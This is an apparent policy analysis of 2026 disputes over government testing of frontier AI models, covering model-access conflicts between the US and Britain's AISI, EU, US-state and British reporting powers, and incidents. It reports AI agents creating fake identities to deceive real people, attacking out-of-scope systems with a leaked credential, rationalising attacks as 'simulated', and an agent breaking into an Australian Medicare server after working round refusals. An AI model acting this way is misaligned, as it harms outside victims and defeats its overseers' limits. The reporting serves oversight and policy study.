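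AISI urged caution in drawing conclusions from so few events under such unusual conditions. It could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, or to what extent the agent believed that the people it was deceiving were part of a fictional test.

The runs were also not independent, so the share in which each model misbehaved, about one in five for Mythos 5 and one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, is not a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave in general. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came in a run where it picked up a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and it might have done nothing wrong without that credential.

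The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and a score for finding the protected data would not have revealed the behaviour. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Out-Law reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, later that day.

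AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery and a day before publication, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI replied publicly on the day AISI published its report. It described the two actions by its model, thanked AISI, and promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and how quickly testers must report an incident. Henrys, in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*, understood OpenAI to mean that the prompt had forbidden the model to use the internet. OpenAI was less definite. According to its post, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

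Anthropic confirmed that its agent had created the false identities. In a statement quoted the same day in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026), it stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions" of the test and said there was no evidence of an escape. By 31 August it was more critical of its models, attributing the AISI incident and the July break-ins partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

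Outside observers disagreed about who was to blame. Willison (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, told LBC that Anthropic did not have as good a handle on its models as it thought. Both have a point. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. But nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and a careful human tester with the same vague instructions would have known not to.

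Later tests suggest that more than one model has this problem. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these figures don't predict how the models will behave in the real world.

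The incident has also changed how institutes and developers run tests. AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It asks testers to keep the model off the internet by default and to try to break their own test environment before they start. It also asks them to state the limits of the exercise in every prompt and to have a monitor that can end a run as soon as the model exceeds those limits.

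These are sensible precautions, and AISI had already decided on several of them. They also give a developer more influence over how a government tests its model. Under the 2023 terms, developers agreed not to log AISI's tests. Now, if a tester wants to give an unreleased Claude model internet access, Anthropic expects to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. A real attacker would have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what the model can do.

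## Who can withhold a model from an institute?

Anthropic can set conditions for outside tests because it can decline to send the model. A developer's home government can also press it to decline. Nearly all the leading developers are American, so AISI depends on the White House as well as on the companies. In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American testers had seen them.

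### The American events of June and July

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models early. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

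Under the order, a developer can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Because these partners get the model before the public does, the American preview may begin well over a month before the public launch. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the order closely will give it access only after the Americans. The order leaves unclear whether a foreign institute counts. The partners' role under the order is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits a bank or a power company better than another government's testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, describes the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, ahead of every other partner.

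Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two versions of an Anthropic model released on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for a small number of organisations that would use it to defend their software. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Read literally, the ban also covered AISI's British testers, even if Anthropic wanted to give them access.

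The department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic was disputing how dangerous the model was and the official was complaining about the company's behavior.

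Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and confine Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised to give American evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and to provide technical staff to work with them.

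AISI's incident report shows that it was nevertheless running Mythos 5 by 25 July, with the cyber filters off. The restriction to American organisations must have had an exception or been loosened within weeks, though nobody has explained which. This makes it less likely that the US government had simply decided to keep such models from British testers.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a developer's products. At the government's request, OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

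### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models because it has decided what standard they must meet, who may have them early and when they may go on sale. He made this case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and took it further in the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October. In his view, no single step created a licence, but the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every developer that came after, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary "in name only".

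An authority that controls early access to models could keep out a foreign institute such as AISI. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the White House's framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House has not published it, so the question remains open.

Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a president doing so without a statute, published rules or court review, because that discretion would also let an administration favour one company over its rival. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calling the order a de facto and involuntary licensing regime.

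The administration says the framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Just Security added that the order couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it invoked no statute allowing one, and that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also found export-control law a strained fit for the action against Anthropic.

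Those legal doubts might encourage a developer to refuse a request, but its model could be off the market while a court considered the case. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Lutnick's words are also hard to reconcile with the official position. CyberScoop quotes him saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

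"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Fable 5, at least once the controls were in place. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is weaker, because the company obeyed a request it disliked and one can only guess what would have happened if it had refused. In one respect, the developers are worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, which would normally specify the threshold, the deadline and how to appeal. De Mooy, who thinks review before release is reasonable in principle, points out that the government long published the key length that triggered export rules for encryption while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Officials could do something similar for AI.

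The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favorable to the order. It argues that the administration ruled out a mandatory regime but started to build what such a regime would most need, a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved organisations only. AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. In its announcement, which is the best evidence of what happened, Anthropic said that only "a set of US organisations" had the model, and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and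 abroad. It did not say whether the government had asked for the restriction.

The same week, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. The Cabinet Office cited this test when reporters asked about Anthropic.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also had to answer to Parliament. Liam Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the BIST Committee), which was called the Business and Trade Committee in September. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting, made for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and had then offered a date when members would be away. The letter doesn't mention Mythos 5.1.

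In a letter to Byrne that month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had said from the start that nobody outside the United States could use the withheld model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI was in daily conversation with developers, including Anthropic. He also said that AISI's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The letter confirms on the record that AISI lacked access, but it repeats what Anthropic had already announced and does not explain why the company had restricted the model to the United States.

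On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the reason was that "they're American companies", and that the White House had treated every new frontier model this way.

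All the sources for the request are anonymous. Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. These accounts are decent evidence that somebody made a request, since an American official defended the policy and the British official had no obvious reason to invent one. But Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have complied, so the link to Mythos 5.1 is an inference. Neither company would comment, and it isn't certain that AISI missed all three of the models launched on 22 September.

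Even if it did, AISI would have lost less than it lost with Mythos 5.1. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can use it as any customer can, but it has no time to report faults before the launch and doesn't get a version with reduced safeguards. Testers can't buy access to a model that only approved American organisations may use.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini belongs to Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, and Narayan did not name the other models. When reporters asked about access more broadly, he talked about future testing. The Indian Express quotes him as "very confident" that, after conversations with the Americans, "we will be able to test the latest generation of models". He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology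 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so it is hard to say exactly what access it had regained.

### Security, commerce or protectionism?

The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make its own systems secure before partners got the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities will find them in American government networks too, and a period of exclusive access gives officials time to fix them. The explanation also fits the June order, which puts the government ahead of other partners, and Anthropic's statement that it was working with the government to widen access.

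GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain, because AISI tested it before release even though OpenAI rates its cyber capability as "critical". If the American policy covered every new frontier model, either US testers finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or OpenAI gave AISI access without waiting for them. AISI's testing of Astra and its use of Mythos 5 in July are both consistent with a rule that US testers go first, but not with a ban on foreign testers.

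Commercial caution could have produced the same result without any request. Anthropic had lost two products for nineteen days in June. It was also in litigation with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. A company in that position might well keep its strongest cyber model inside the United States until officials told it otherwise. Outsiders cannot distinguish this caution from obedience to a security policy, and the two explanations probably overlap.

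Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so the decision was probably not meant to punish AISI, which had published its report on the July incident four weeks earlier. None of the officials quoted in the press said that Anthropic withheld the model because it had become wary of the institute. But the company did have reason to worry about how outsiders tested its models, and had just asked them to adopt stricter practices.

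British officials told the Financial Times they feared that the decision on Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The American official's first reason, that "they're American companies", does sound protectionist. It didn't help that Burnham was in New York that week asking for common global principles on AI, with a leading role for AISI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

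Protectionism normally means shielding domestic firms from foreign competitors, though, and AISI doesn't sell a rival model. The word better describes the treatment of British companies that might have used Mythos 5.1 to defend their networks, since American companies got it first. The most likely explanation for AISI's lack of access is an American policy of reviewing models first, reinforced by the developers' memory of what happened in June. That judgement would have to change if US officials finished reviewing Mythos 5.1 and AISI still couldn't get it.

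### The threat of losing access

An institute that expects to need a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. The developer could retaliate quietly by sending the next model late, or by sending a version that refuses too much to be useful. After September, AISI also has to consider whether a report will annoy officials in Washington. Such self-censorship would be hard to detect, because a report AISI had softened would look much like a report on a safer model.

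AISI's publications since the dispute show no sign of it. It published its unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. In October it returned to Mythos 5, the model behind its July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it which targets were in scope. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by arguing, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

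Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommended that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. The conclusion is uncomfortable for Anthropic, which had stressed the permissive conditions of the original test. AISI published it less than two months after missing Mythos 5.1.

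This is some evidence against the fear, but the case is unusual. AISI had caused the July incident itself and could hardly avoid explaining it, and it had made the worst facts public before the dispute began. Outsiders also cannot count the reports AISI decided not to write. A better test would compare AISI's drafts with the published versions. Researchers could also check whether AISI writes more harshly about open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission, than about closed models of similar ability.

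British officials have been tactful about the access dispute. In its September statement, the government praised its close work with the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic, and made no complaint. Ministers have many reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington, so their tact reveals little about how AISI's scientists write up a dangerous model. AISI's slowness in meeting Byrne's committee also reveals little about this, because it began in July, well before Anthropic withheld anything.

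By contrast, CAISI's own government can put heavy pressure on a developer that refuses to cooperate. CAISI's freedom to criticise depends more on that government, which told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but the public heard it from Anthropic, which was trying to get the model back on sale.

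## What can governments require developers to show or report?

The European Union can order developers to hand over documents and let officials test their models, and can fine those that refuse. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. None of these governments has a general right to question the engineers who trained a model.

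| What the law reaches | European Union | US states | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The Commission can demand them | Developers publish safety frameworks; California also receives summaries of some risk assessments | Voluntary |
| Models | Up to the access the developer's own employees have | No testing by officials | Voluntary |
| Staff | The company decides who answers | Protection for employees who come forward | Voluntary |
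| Incidents | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Critical safety incidents, to a state office | No duty specific to AI |
| Audits | The Commission can appoint experts for an evaluation | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | None required |

### The European Union: from request to penalty

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. These include every frontier model on sale in the EU. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

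If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its new model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, it can begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *Article 91* then allows a formal request for the documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission asked for all forty of a developer's tests and got a summary of thirty-seven, it could fine the developer for the omission.

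The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers answer the Commission's requests for information under Article 91. The article does not let the Commission choose who answers, so a dissenting view from the researcher who ran the tests may never reach it.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model without first asking for documents to investigate a systemic risk across the EU, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge compliance without knowing how a developer trained a model and what the model can do.

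The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, provides for access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds and require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests. In 2023 Britain had to negotiate for a similar promise about logging, and it did not get the weights.

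Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply with these requests can be fined. If the developer offers suitable commitments in dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

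The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and one with a turnover below €500 million could owe up to €15 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure and failing to provide access to a model. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

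Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings. AI developers get the same procedural rights that companies already have under EU product law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

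A dangerous model might do damage long before this process ended, so the July regulation also allows interim measures. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The effect would be comparable to that of the US Commerce Department's action on Fable 5 in June, but the European decision would rest on a published law written for AI models.

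### Experts, secrets and the first months of enforcement

The Commission can do an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, or recruit others through an open call or a procurement procedure. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced testers of frontier models work for organisations with such contracts. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but a developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves a lack of independence.

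Experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require a company to mark its trade secrets, justify each claim, and supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission may also decide that disclosure matters more than secrecy, but it must give the company a week to object. These rules make blanket claims of secrecy harder to sustain than under a private contract with an institute.

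The file may also contain secrets belonging to other companies, such as a business that built a product on the model and complained about it. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read those documents in full, but its own employees can't. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers.

Developers' duties under these rules have applied since August 2025, but the power to evaluate models took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The detailed procedures followed on 10 August. In the meantime, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed other parts of the Act, but Articles 91, 92 and 93 are not marked as new or amended in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July.

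The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation or a fine under these powers in their first four months. A finished case would be surprising so soon, and the Commission can hold a structured dialogue or request documents without telling the public. The European powers are currently the strongest in law, but no public case yet shows how well they work against a developer that resists.

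### The American states and Congress

The state laws rely mostly on what developers publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

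California also receives some information that the public doesn't. About every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a model on its own research for months before anyone outside can test it. But the law gives state officials no right to run the model to check the company's summary.

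SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering death or injury that results from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

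The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more, because a court case over such a statement would damage a company's reputation as well as cost it money.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

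Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. Unlike the other two, it requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor who can see internal records may notice that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The audit will be less useful where the framework is as vague as many of those that Stelling and colleagues graded.

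Congress has not passed a comparable law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law has not passed either. If Congress doesn't pass these bills before its current term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

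### Britain's missing powers

In 2026, British bodies outside government called for British regulators to have powers like the EU's. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene over harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, asked for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones.

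The most detailed proposal came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's protections. The committee praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. Events earlier in the year support the points about access and disagreements. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could confirm that the model's safeguards worked.

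The committee had heard on 13 October from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of four developers, then from AISI and senior officials. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe, and that each company judges whether its own models meet them. One developer could therefore release a model that another would have held back, without either breaking its word.

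The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and report incidents and near misses. A material change to a system would trigger a new assessment. The committee also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers.

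Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. One advantage of separating the last two jobs is that the regulator could investigate AISI's own mistakes. When AISI's agents targeted real people in July, AISI investigated and reported on its own test. But the regulator would need its own skilled testers, who are scarce and expensive, or would have to rely on AISI's judgement. The EU gave both jobs to the AI Office.

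A British law would also be hard to apply to some models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the companies building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain. That would give a developer a strong reason to cooperate before launching a general product, but less reason before releasing a restricted one like Mythos 5.1. If the US government told a company not to share a model and British law required it to, the company might delay its British launch.

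The government has not committed to the proposed bill. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July, Narayan said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. After the October hearing, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Governments normally answer a select committee's report within two months, so a formal reply to this one is not due until January.

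ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Burnham has since told a committee of MPs that developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He presented these as principles for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These principles overlap a good deal with the committee's recommendations, but the committee had warned that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

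### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia is a good test of all these laws. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's later notice, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

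The portal held aggregate statistics and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But the agent had worked round a series of refusals. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who studies existential risk, considered the incident a significant escalation from earlier ones.

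The breach happened on 18 June, American time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August during a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face incident, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay from breach to notice at 84 days. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal*. OpenAI had good reason to check, but it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

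The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the breach. Where the developer has to report, time is counted from 11 August, when OpenAI discovered the breach. Laws and bills not yet in force are treated as if they had been in force then.

| Rules | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom? | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 26 August, if it qualified |
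| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably not | State authorities | 14 August, if it qualified |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Doubtful | AI Office | About 16 August, if it qualified |
| Britain, current AI rules | No | Nobody | None |
| Britain, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No; the duty falls on the victim | British authorities | 24 hours, for a serious attack |

The breach falls outside California's definition because nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI itself. New York's definitions closely follow California's, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. The Illinois law was not in force either. These laws cover catastrophes and a few warning signs of them, but not an agent that breaks into a government server and does little damage.

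It is less certain whether EU rules would have called for a report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines these incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agent had done the same to a French health portal, OpenAI could have argued that none of these results had occurred. But the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Running unauthorised commands on a government server could well count as such a breach. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so OpenAI might still have objected that the agent was an internal version without the usual public safeguards.

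Even a report filed on time could have gone to the wrong government. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and other American authorities, but doesn't require anyone to warn a foreign victim. Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare, needed to know that its server had a security flaw, and it would not have learned this from a confidential report filed in Sacramento or Brussels.

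Britain's bill has a different weakness. According to ITPro, it will require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. An operator can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and Services Australia hadn't noticed this one when OpenAI wrote to it. Data protection law wouldn't have helped either, because the agent apparently took no personal data. The committee's proposed duty to report near misses would fit the case better if it covered internal tests and required developers to warn the victim as well as the regulator.

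A reporting deadline would still have addressed only part of the delay. Of the 84 days, 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and no duty that starts at discovery could have shortened that period. To find the breach sooner, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely while they ran. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was therefore right to list weak controls on training and internal use as a gap separate from incident reporting.

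The Australian government lost more time after the notice arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. A named contact at each end would have saved most of that time and would need no new law.

Australia had no statute that specifically required a developer to report such an incident. Its task force is also considering whether the breach was a crime. Chiodo argued that governments should enforce existing hacking laws before writing new ones. Prosecution might make developers more careful, but hacking laws generally don't require the intruder to tell the victim. A prosecutor might also struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the breach.

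On 10 November the Australian government announced that frontier developers operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) sets out how a parliamentary committee would implement the plan. Companies that train their models abroad, as OpenAI does, could meet the requirements through the international network of institutes. Regulators could not base a penalty on what a company was forced to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, but they could investigate independently.

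None of this is law yet. The committee also wants evaluators embedded at developers, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. The EU's rules already allow employee-level access to a model, but an evaluator inside the company could also see how its staff respond when an agent does something it shouldn't.

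## When may a developer's staff speak to a government body?

A developer's employee can speak to officials at little risk if her employer has approved the conversation. Without approval, she could lose her job and face a lawsuit unless a whistleblower law protects her. These laws differ on who may report, what they may report and to whom, and most are poorly suited to reports made to AISI or CAISI.

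Developers authorise most of their staff's contact with government bodies. An engineer who explains to AISI's testers why a model refused a request is doing her job, and so are the technical staff whom Anthropic promised to American evaluators after the Fable 5 affair. She risks little if she stays within what the company has approved. But the approval may cover only certain subjects, documents or messaging apps. If she is unsure of the limits, she may say less than she is allowed to, or learn afterwards that she said too much.

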